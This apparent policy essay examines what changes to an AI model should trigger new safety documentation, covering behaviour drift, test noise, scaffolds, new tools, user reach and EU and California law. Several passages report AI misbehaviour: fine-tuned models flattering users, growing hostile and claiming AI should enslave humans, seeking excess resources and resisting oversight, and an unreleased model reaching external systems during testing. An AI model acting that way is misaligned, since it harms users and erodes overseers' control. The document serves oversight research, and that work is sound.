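A general profile can miss the changes that matter most to a safety report. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that profile distances do not suit changes that only improve a model's performance on a few specific tasks. None of their four domains covers biology or cybersecurity. A developer could fine-tune a model on laboratory methods for growing dangerous viruses without much effect on its general reasoning, and the distance would stay small. They mention fine-tuning for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a change that might affect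 a model's risk, but set the question aside. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model is a new general-purpose model, but it makes the profile unsafe as the only trigger for safety documentation.

Overall scores can hide changes in behaviour in the same way. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested a deliberately altered model on seven aspects of its behaviour. The overall score did not move, but the model's willingness to accept human oversight and its tendency to seek more resources or access than a task needed both shifted clearly. Because Kaplan had picked out these two results for their size, he retested both aspects with new questions, and the shift towards self-interest appeared again.

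### Changes in behaviour without changes in capability

A model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a "propensity profile" to cover such changes, but leave its development to others. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why such a profile is needed. OpenAI withdrew the update because it flattered users, not because of any new ability.

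Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, define a behavioural shift as a change in a chosen measure of behaviour that exceeds a set threshold. This definition could serve as a trigger for safety documentation. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice and tested both versions on 93 prompts describing medical emergencies. The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 10.8%, a fall of about 18 percentage points, which exceeded their threshold of 10.

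As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy in the same way on correct medical advice, and its rate did not change significantly. The harmful content, rather than fine-tuning itself, therefore seems to have caused the fall. The rate also fell in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 46.2% to 2.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from a fall of 8.6 points to one of 29, so the evidence for a real decline is good, but the evidence that it exceeded 10 points is weaker.

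Ciaperoni and colleagues did not report general capability scores, so their experiment cannot show that capability held steady. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes software for finding and repairing such changes, includes a case with both measurements. Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,000 doctor-patient conversations only slightly lowered its score on a medical question set, from 52.5% to 50.6%. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. This update would probably not have met a capability trigger, although the model had begun explaining how to make illegal substances.

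Adding a refusal test would not catch every such change either. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Models altered in this way typically still refused openly harmful requests, so they could have passed a refusal test.

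A developer also cannot infer from the kind of training how much a model's behaviour has changed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares medical versions of the same Llama 3.1 8B model on high-risk medical questions. The original model gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time, one medical version 61.2% and another 4.8%. A rule that required a report for every medical fine-tune would treat the two medical versions alike, but testing them directly would show the difference.

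### Separating change from noise

Anyone who sets a threshold for behaviour change needs to know how much the measurement varies when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan tested this by sampling each model twice on the same questions. On the self-interest questions, two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A rule that required a new report for every 2-point change would therefore often require one for a model that hadn't changed.

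Conversely, a test can be too coarse for its threshold. Kaplan calculated the smallest change that each set of questions would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, it was about 3 points for a model that almost always gave the desired answer and 6.5 to 11 points for models with more varied answers. With his 35 HarmBench questions, it was 11 to 23 points, so a developer using that test could honestly report "no significant change" after a 10-point drop in refusals.

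Halving the smallest change a test can detect takes four times as many questions. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the tested models' own randomness, so a better AI grader would have helped little. Testing more behaviours also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a developer runs seven independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% when nothing has changed. Repeating a positive test before acting on it would remove many of those alarms but require more testing.

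### One model, many scores

Results also depend on how the tester runs the model. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of medical advice containing different shares of harmful answers. He measured how much less often it turned down unneeded resources or access than a version fine-tuned only on correct advice. He ran the test both with and without the model's step-by-step reasoning.

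| Harmful share of the training answers | Change with reasoning on (points) | Change with reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At a 75% share, a developer who tested only with reasoning on would have detected no change. Operators who switched reasoning off to save time or money would have run a model that behaved very differently. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off. He deliberately altered small models, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

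GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, is a larger and more public example. It was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. On the same day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the scaffold. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses a standard scaffold that lets any company's model carry forward the notes it selects. The other uses features OpenAI designed for its own model to preserve hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations.

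In the standard scaffold, Astra's score also depended on reasoning effort, rising from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. Oddly, it scored higher with reasoning off (35.2%) than at low effort. In the scaffold with OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Comparing models tested on different scaffolds can give a false measure of change. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. TNW had published the comparison itself, but only Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. Astra scored 62.7% on that scaffold, a gain that would still have met any plausible capability trigger. For a modest update, a 37-point difference between scaffolds could easily create an apparent leap or hide a real one.

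A capability trigger therefore has to specify the scaffold and reasoning settings, which must be the same for both models. Pacchiardi and colleagues classify scaffolds as changes outside the model, which suggests holding them constant. The standard scaffold works well for this, but a test with the developer's own features may better reflect what customers can get the model to do. ARC Prize has decided to report both results.

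### Saturated and unreliable tests

A test stops measuring improvement once models reach the top of its scale. OpenAI says Astra has saturated three tests: ARC-AGI-3, which had been public for only about six months; FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems (98%); and ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test (100%). A later model could be far better at finding and exploiting security flaws and still score 100% on ExploitBench, so a trigger based on a change in that score would miss the improvement.

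Two tests of the same domain can also show different gains for the same model. Willison lists Astra at 100% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.6 Sol at 78.5%, a gain of 21.5 points. On ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, the scores were 42.4% and 30.3%, a gain of 12.1 points. A 15-point trigger would therefore require a new report if it were applied to ExploitBench but not if it were applied to ExploitGym. A developer that switches to a harder test when the old one saturates must also run the earlier model on the new test to measure the gain.

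Profiles based on difficulty levels may stay useful longer than a single percentage score, because testers can add harder questions at the top of the scale. They still need questions hard enough to distinguish leading models from one another.

Faulty grading is another source of error. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes gave incoherent answers to safety questions, which automated graders judged unreliably. Conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning could change with the choice of benchmark or grader. In Kaplan's study, the grading model flagged only 77% of a set of medical answers known to be harmful, though it flagged none of the correct ones.

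Kaplan argues that a grader's errors largely cancel out when the same grader scores a model before and after an update. This is an advantage of measuring change instead of an absolute level of safety, but it depends on the grader making the same errors on both versions. If an update makes a model incoherent, as in some of the cases that Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe, the grader may make different errors on the new answers than it made on the old ones.

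### The cost of testing every update

Under this trigger, a developer has to test every release to learn whether it needs a report, including those that turn out not to need one. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this "moderately burdensome". They point out that if regulators adopted the companion study's method for identifying general-purpose models, developers could reuse the profiles that method already requires.

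Costs vary widely with the kind of test. Each of ARC Prize's runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. The 12 combinations of scaffold and reasoning effort in its results cost about $359,000 in total, for one model on one benchmark. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but they would be a noticeable expense for a developer that releases an update every two weeks. ARC-AGI-3 is unusually demanding because the model must play through long games. Multiple-choice questions or short conversations of the kind Kaplan used need far less computation.

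To reduce the burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose looking for signals that predict behavioural change but are easier to measure, such as the amount of data or compute used in fine-tuning. They outline an experiment on quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less numerical precision so that it needs less computing power to run. Researchers would reduce several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how far each model's profile moved. If the number of bits predicted that distance well, a regulator could set the threshold in bits, and developers could skip the full test.

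According to the study, different training methods will probably need separate experiments, since two methods can use the same compute and have different effects. The study also describes adding a skill as much harder than removing one, so the same amount of fine-tuning could produce a small gain or a large loss. The two medical versions of Llama had unsafe-response rates of 4.8% and 61.2%, which suggests that compute and the amount of fine-tuning would be least reliable as signals of changes in behaviour.

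### Testing only for dangerous capabilities

A narrower trigger would rely only on dangerous-capability tests, for example in cyberattack and biological weapons, instead of the general profile. Companies already use such tests internally under their safety frameworks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, the company began testing it more often. A documentation rule could require a new public report when a model crosses such a threshold.

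This version addresses the weakness of general profiles by measuring the abilities that could cause the most severe harm. It would also reduce false alarms, because it would ignore improvements in areas such as translation or essay writing. Pacchiardi and colleagues offer tools that could support it. They note that answer-level comparisons can focus on one domain, with a verdict that applies only to that domain. The L-infinity distance would also suit a profile of dangerous capabilities, because a leap in cyberattack skills would count in full even if every other score stayed the same.

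The trigger for safety documentation would need to respond to changes as well as to fixed levels. Once a model has passed a fixed level of danger, that level cannot separate trivial updates from major ones, and a fixed compute threshold has the same problem. A series of large gains below the level could also go undocumented. A rule could instead require a report when a model first crosses a level and again after each further gain of a set size. This would require tests hard enough to measure those gains.

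Dangerous-capability tests would still miss most of the behavioural changes described above. The clinical model in *SafeTune* became more willing to help with illegal requests but showed no sign of new knowledge. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on flawed code became hostile in ordinary conversation. GPT-4o's flattery affected a widely used product, but no list of catastrophic abilities would include it. To catch such changes, a developer would have to add behavioural tests, run them with reasoning both on and off, and use enough questions to detect any shift that the rule treats as significant.

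## New tools, new modalities and deployment reach as tests

The harm a model can do depends partly on what it can connect to and who can use it. A model with only a chat window can describe how to break into a server, but it can attempt the break-in if given a programming tool and a network connection. Tests of capability and behaviour compare one version of a model with another, so they miss these changes if the developer leaves the model and its test settings alone. A deployment test would require a new safety report after a change in what a model can connect to or who can use it, even without further training.

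OpenAI's risk ratings already describe models together with their tools. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the rating means the model can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

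A deployment test is also easy to apply. A developer may need hundreds of questions to find out whether a model has become more willing to help criminals, but it knows without any testing that it has added a web browser, and its customers usually know too.

### What each kind of change adds

Web browsing exposes a model to text written by strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. OpenAI tested deep research against this attack. Browsing also lets a model combine scattered facts about a private person into one profile. Outsiders can easily tell that a product has a browser, because it cites the pages it has read, but they can't see which sites the developer blocks.

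A model that can run code can act on its own suggestions without a person, so a mistake or a hostile instruction can delete files or attack other machines. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the code runs, determines how far the damage spreads. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new requirements for stronger sandboxes around code that models write in the company's research systems. Customers can see that a product runs code but cannot check how well its sandbox would withstand an attack.

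Computer control lets a model click and type as a person would, so it can act on any website or program the user has open. If the user has logged in to a bank or email account, a successful prompt injection can cost them money or leak private emails. OpenAI wrote a separate system card for Operator, its web-browsing agent, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cites that card alongside the one for o1, a reasoning model. Users notice computer control at once but are less likely to notice if the developer stops asking them to confirm each purchase.

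New types of input give attackers new routes, such as the image attacks in the deep research tests. New types of output allow new kinds of misuse. For example, a model that speaks may be able to imitate a real person's voice. Outsiders can check a model's modalities (its types of input and output) more easily than almost anything else about it. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires each transparency report to list the types of output a model supports, but not the types of input, so the list would not change if a text model began to accept photographs or recordings.

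Giving a model more computation per answer can strengthen its existing abilities, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores at different effort levels showed, even though it adds no new way to act. If a developer tested a model only at low effort and later offered the maximum, the safety report would understate what the model could do for customers. Outsiders will notice a new mode with its own name, such as Google's Deep Think, but they may miss a change to the default effort, because the only visible signs may be slower answers or larger bills, which can have other causes.

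When a developer lets customers fine-tune a model, its safety report no longer describes all the versions in use. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, as in the *SafeTune* experiment, or make it hostile in unrelated conversations, as Betley and colleagues found with GPT-4o. The developer normally advertises the service, so outsiders know customers can alter the model, but they rarely see the altered versions.

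Publishing the weights is the clearest case, because the model itself does not change. Some safeguards in OpenAI's framework, such as monitoring use and limiting access to trusted people, depend on the company running the model, so they do not work once anyone can run a copy. OpenAI was able to withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but a developer cannot withdraw published weights. Anyone can check that the weights are public, but nobody can reliably count the copies or see what people do with them.

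Outsiders can see most new features but few changes to the limits on them. A rule that mentioned only new features would not apply when a developer gives an existing tool wider permissions.

### Where a model ends and a system begins

Many of these changes affect only the software around the model, so it is unclear whether a rule about models applies to them. The EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers of models and providers of systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two terms. It found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, and many of those described a model only by its relation to a system. California's law further blurs the distinction by defining an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system".

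Sun and colleagues propose that a neural network model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, or design. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, while adding a browser or a content filter changes only the system.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it has already mattered in several legal disputes. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had drawn out the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, although the model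 may still have contained the data. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mainly because their privacy laws differ. None of these disputes concerned safety reports, but they show that a company can benefit from attributing a problem to the model rather than the rest of the system, or the reverse.

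A documentation rule that covers only the model would miss changes to scaffolds. Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the same weights, so comparing the weights would show no change. The European Commission acknowledges in its answers to common questions that some models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". In their study of modified models, Pacchiardi and colleagues leave open how far regulators should take scaffolds into account.

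One practical reason to require documentation only for the model is that many companies build products on the same few models, and a developer cannot report on every tool a customer attaches. This is much less of a problem when the developer supplies the tools itself. OpenAI built both deep research and the model inside it, so it knew what it was adding. A rule could cover the tools a developer ships with its own model and leave customers' tools to the law on AI systems.

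### OpenAI's deployment-condition trigger

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, covers changes to how an existing model is deployed. The framework applies when a launch or update could plausibly take a model past a dangerous-capability threshold and no earlier Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks. One example is "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant new features.

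OpenAI's internal Capabilities Report collects test results, and its internal Safeguards Report explains how the company will keep the remaining risk low. Before adding a tool, OpenAI therefore has to consider whether the model could do more with it than earlier tests showed, and whether the existing protections would still work. Deployments that fall under the framework go through automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

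A new tool is less likely to meet this trigger if the original tests were thorough. OpenAI aims to test each model at its most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds and in a version that almost never refuses. If the company plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model during testing. A developer that has already tested a model with a browser and a programming tool has less to learn when it adds them to the product, so it could avoid writing a new report for every feature. But OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better scaffolds.

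These tests also address only some of the risks of new tools. They estimate what an attacker could get out of a model in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A prompt injection attack through a browser may cost one person their savings. That loss would not meet the trigger, although OpenAI covered prompt injection in its deep research card.

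The trigger also does not always lead to a public document. OpenAI promises to publish its findings "for major deployments" but does not define "major". A new tool could therefore require tests whose results nobody outside the company sees.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with new laws, has a related trigger for updating reports on models under the EU AI Act. OpenAI says it will update a model's report, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example is a model whose use or integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk. This could cover a new tool even if the model's own abilities had not changed.

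### User numbers in the EU AI Act

A model's audience can grow without any new feature. The EU AI Act treats systemic risk as increasing with both a model's capabilities and its reach. Annex XIII lists criteria for judging whether a model's impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced models, including its input and output types, the tools it has access to, and its number of registered end-users, for which the Act gives no figure. Another criterion is high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union.

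Reaching 10,000 business users does not by itself bring a model under the EU AI Act's stricter rules, because *Article 51* requires a Commission decision that takes the annex's criteria into account. User numbers therefore help determine which models the rules cover, but not which updates a developer needs to document.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the Joint Research Centre, defines a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it by giving it inputs to which it responds. Someone who only reads an article written by AI does not count. If such readers counted, every internet user could be within reach of the major models and the measure would be useless.

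The study proposes counting the users who send more than N requests to a model within a period T, such as a month. N should be more than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. Operators of websites that do not require registration would count IP addresses instead, which is less exact because one person may use several. Every organisation that offers a model to enough users would report its count each month, whether or not it developed the model. The authority would add up the counts for each model.

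An application programming interface (API), the connection through which other software uses a model, makes it harder to count users because a single API customer may run an app with a million of them. Röttger and colleagues therefore want the operators of such apps to report as well. Suppose a developer's chat site has 2 million users in a month and its API has 3,000 customers, one of which runs a travel app with 500,000 users. The developer's figures add up to 2,003,000, and the app's report raises the total to 2,503,000. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the overall effect to be negligible.

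A reach test would depend on companies' own user counts, because outsiders have no good substitute for them. Downloads, web searches and press coverage measure a model's popularity, but not how many people in the EU used it last month. Surveys don't work either, because few ChatGPT users know which version of a model answered them.

Too little information is public for the study to recommend exact thresholds. It estimates that companies would have to report once they had thousands of users, which would bring in hundreds of providers, and that a model's reach would become relevant to systemic risk only at millions of users. It suggests collecting reports for several months before officials set the final thresholds.

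### Estimating reach before launch

A new model has no users until its developer releases it, so a rule based on monthly user counts cannot require a safety report on launch day. The study also counts each version of a model separately, so if a developer replaced the model in a popular product overnight, the new version would start at zero even though millions of people would use it the next morning.

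A developer could instead count the people who will have access. It knows roughly how many accounts will be able to use the model on the first day, and whether it is opening access to one paid plan or to everyone. OpenAI in effect used such a rule when it tied the deep research card to wider access. The preamble to the EU AI Act allows for similar forward-looking thresholds, which could take into account how a company will place a model on the market or "the number of users it may affect".

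Counting accounts would overstate use, but the figure would be available in time. Account counts would not work for published weights, because people can run those without an account. Röttger and colleagues leave such private use out of their count because they do not expect it to add much to totals in the millions.

### Exposure and danger

The main objection to a reach test is that the number of users measures exposure, not danger. A spelling tool might have a hundred million users and do little harm, while a model that could help design a pathogen would be dangerous with five hundred. Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, but they are concerned with the cumulative effects of ordinary use. A model might favour one side in politics, repeat gender stereotypes in stories or treat American customs as the norm. Each conversation would have little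 effect, but millions of them could gradually change what a society believes. They consider these harms less severe than those from the most capable models, but almost certainly happening now.

The number of users matters a great deal for harms that occur in a small share of conversations. Suppose that one conversation in a million goes badly wrong and that each user has ten conversations a month. With 1,000 users, the developer should expect one bad conversation about every eight years. With 100 million users, it should expect 1,000 a month. This calculation is much less useful for a catastrophe that a single malicious user could cause, because keeping that person out matters more than keeping the number of users low.

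User numbers also don't show where people use a model. A hospital or a power company may have only a few users whose mistakes could affect many people. Röttger and colleagues note that reach could also mean this, but they do not study it.

Reach therefore works better combined with another test than alone. A small change in behaviour might justify a new report for a product with millions of users but not for a trial with a few hundred. The report would also have to cover the political or cultural bias that makes reach a concern. The study notes that all four main risks in the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice came from frontier capabilities, with discrimination and threats to democracy as secondary considerations. If a large audience triggered only another round of bioweapons tests, readers would learn little about bias.

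### Models that are still under test

All these triggers are based on the assumption that danger to outsiders begins with release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the company whose platform hosts AI models. A rule tied to public release would not have required documentation before the incident.

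OpenAI's response in August included internal safeguards that depended largely on which tools a model could use, but it did not make tool access a trigger for public reports. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools.

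OpenAI has also begun to disclose some risks before release. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the then-unreleased Astra. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

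California's law treats release and internal use separately. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Sharing the model with a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so it does not require a report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

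The public cannot read these summaries. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one change to the bill removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with this law, and the framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight.

A quarterly summary may also reach officials long after an incident. California separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an intrusion into another company's computers that hurts nobody would usually not qualify, because it would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or the model would have to deceive its developer to subvert controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic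 risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

There are good reasons to keep some of these documents confidential. A model in training changes constantly, so a public report would soon be out of date, and details of its weaknesses or its sandbox could help attackers. Customers also have little use for a guide to a model they cannot yet use. But the Hugging Face incident shows that waiting for release can leave outsiders exposed. A rule could require a confidential report to officials before a developer first gives an unreleased frontier model tools that might reach outside systems, and a public report at release. Outsiders could rarely tell when a developer had given a model such tools, so officials would have to rely on the developer's records or inspect its systems.

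## "Substantial modification" as a legal test

California requires developers to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. This applies to any kind of substantial modification, regardless of compute, test scores, new tools or user numbers. The EU AI Act uses nearly the same phrase for some AI systems. The Act's concept comes from product safety law, where it determines when an altered machine or device counts as a new product.

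### How product law treats a changed product

Before selling a regulated product in the EU, such as a machine or a medical device, the manufacturer must show through a conformity assessment that the product meets the legal requirements. The assessment describes the product as first sold, so a later change can make the assessment out of date.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) summarises three conditions for treating a changed product as new, set by the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a different hazard or raise the level of risk, and someone must supply the changed product or put it into service. A factory that replaces a worn saw blade with an identical one has only maintained the saw. If it installs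 a motor that drives the blade faster than the guard can withstand, it has created a danger that the initial assessment did not cover. Even when a changed product counts as new, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on the parts that the change did not affect.

The same logic applies to software. The Blue Guide allows manufacturers to treat an update as maintenance if it does not affect compliance. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, a modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. Draft Commission guidance on that law lists factors to consider, including whether an update enables new kinds of attack or makes a known risk more likely.

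### Article 3(23), element by element

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act adapts this idea to AI systems. In practice it matters for high-risk systems, whose providers must carry out a conformity assessment. These systems are safety components of regulated products or serve sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for them until late 2027 or 2028.

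The definition first requires a change, by anyone, to a system already on the market or in service. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

The change must also be one the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. This exempts systems that continue to learn in use, as long as the provider described and assessed the expected changes in advance. For example, a hospital system that recalibrates itself within documented limits remains the same system, but the exemption no longer applies if its performance moves outside those limits.

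Finally, the change must either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the system's intended purpose. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specified, including its context and conditions.

A system that meets all these conditions counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. The preamble to the Act sets a slightly lower bar than the article. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes the preamble as calling for reassessment when a change, such as a new operating system, "may affect" compliance. The article requires that compliance "is affected". If a provider changed the operating system and found no effect on compliance, it could cite the article to argue against reassessment, while a cautious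 regulator could cite the preamble to argue for it.

CERRE, a Brussels think tank, illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification.

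Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past twelve months of applications, or lower the cut-off score for the shortlist. Retraining could slightly shift results between demographic groups, and a lower cut-off could change the risks without any change to the code. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version. For CERRE, whether that is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment covered such an update. Providers therefore have a reason to define the initial assessment broadly, so that fewer later changes count as unforeseen.

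Assessing each system separately can also miss a change in how the systems work together. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system sets its alarms according to the first system's risk scores. A planned update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the update changes what the scores mean, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed the monitoring system.

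### Why general-purpose models do not fit

Article 3(23) depends on a comparison with an earlier assessment, and a general-purpose model has no such assessment. The table applies each element of the test to the retailer's tool and to a general-purpose model.

| Element | Recruitment tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Change after release | Retailer or vendor alters the tool | Developer updates the model |
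| Not foreseen in the initial assessment | Compare the change with the assessment | No conformity assessment to compare with |
| Compliance affected | Check accuracy, bias and human oversight again | High-risk requirements do not apply to the model itself |
| Intended purpose modified | From ranking applicants to judging employees | No single intended purpose |

The last row is a problem even in principle. Ferrario asks what the intended purpose of ChatGPT is. Its technical function is to generate text from prompts, but users can also have it act as a therapist or review scientific papers. If its purpose is to generate text, almost no update to the language model will change that purpose, but if every role counts as a purpose, users can change the purpose without the developer doing anything.

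The AI Act has a separate rule for a system that becomes high-risk because someone changes its intended purpose. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it only adds instructions and does not change the model. It is less clear whether the rule applies when HR staff use an ordinary AI office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. CERRE also describes a developer that gives its assistant tools and the ability to plan. The assistant may then take part in high-risk activities even though no one chose to use it for them.

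This rule is about how people use a system, so it can apply even when the model has not changed. It does not help when a developer greatly changes a model that people continue to use for the same things.

### One pre-training run, one model

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead date a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation, quantisation and merging the weights of several models make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

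Suppose a developer pre-trains a model once, then releases chat, reasoning and compressed versions over several months. Under the guidelines, these are all one model, even if the reasoning version is far more capable. A successor from a new pre-training run would be a new model, however small the improvement. Distillation is still a difficult case because a small model may have had its own large pre-training run before being distilled from a bigger one, which would be a reason to treat it as separate.

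The guidelines still apply the product-law idea of substantial modification to downstream modifiers. Citing the Blue Guide, they treat an outside company as the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual indicator of such a change is the one-third compute rule. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it may be unclear which of them made the modification, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights.

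The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them and can revise them. After a public consultation from April 22 to May 22, 2025, the Commission changed the proposed compute threshold for general-purpose models because the examples behind the earlier figure included research models it considered unrepresentative.

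### The duties that remain

Developers must still document an update when all versions count as one model. They must keep the technical documentation and the information they give to companies that build on the model up to date for as long as the model exists. Open-source developers can be exempt from this duty if their model does not pose systemic risk. All developers must publish a summary of the training data, and the Commission left the rules on when to update that summary to a separate template.

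If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the risk continuously. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. They do not specify how large a change requires repeating the thorough checks. The EU's Code of Practice has more detailed rules on updating reports.

A duty to keep technical documentation up to date covers minor updates too, so a developer cannot escape it by calling a release minor, as it could under a test of newness. But "up to date" is vague, and a developer can let small discrepancies accumulate before revising the documents. The public would rarely notice, because it does not see the documents.

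The Commission does use a test of substantial change in one situation. If a developer has persuaded it that a model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the facts behind that decision later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again. The earlier decision provides the baseline that general-purpose models otherwise lack.

The guidelines also leave open how to treat tests with real users. Developers often put unreleased versions on public comparison sites such as LMArena, give selected customers private previews, or randomly send some users of an existing product to an updated model. The AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". The Act has a supervised procedure for such tests of high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. If the updated version belongs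 to a model already on the market, the duty to keep its documentation current arguably also covers the test.

### California's undefined phrase

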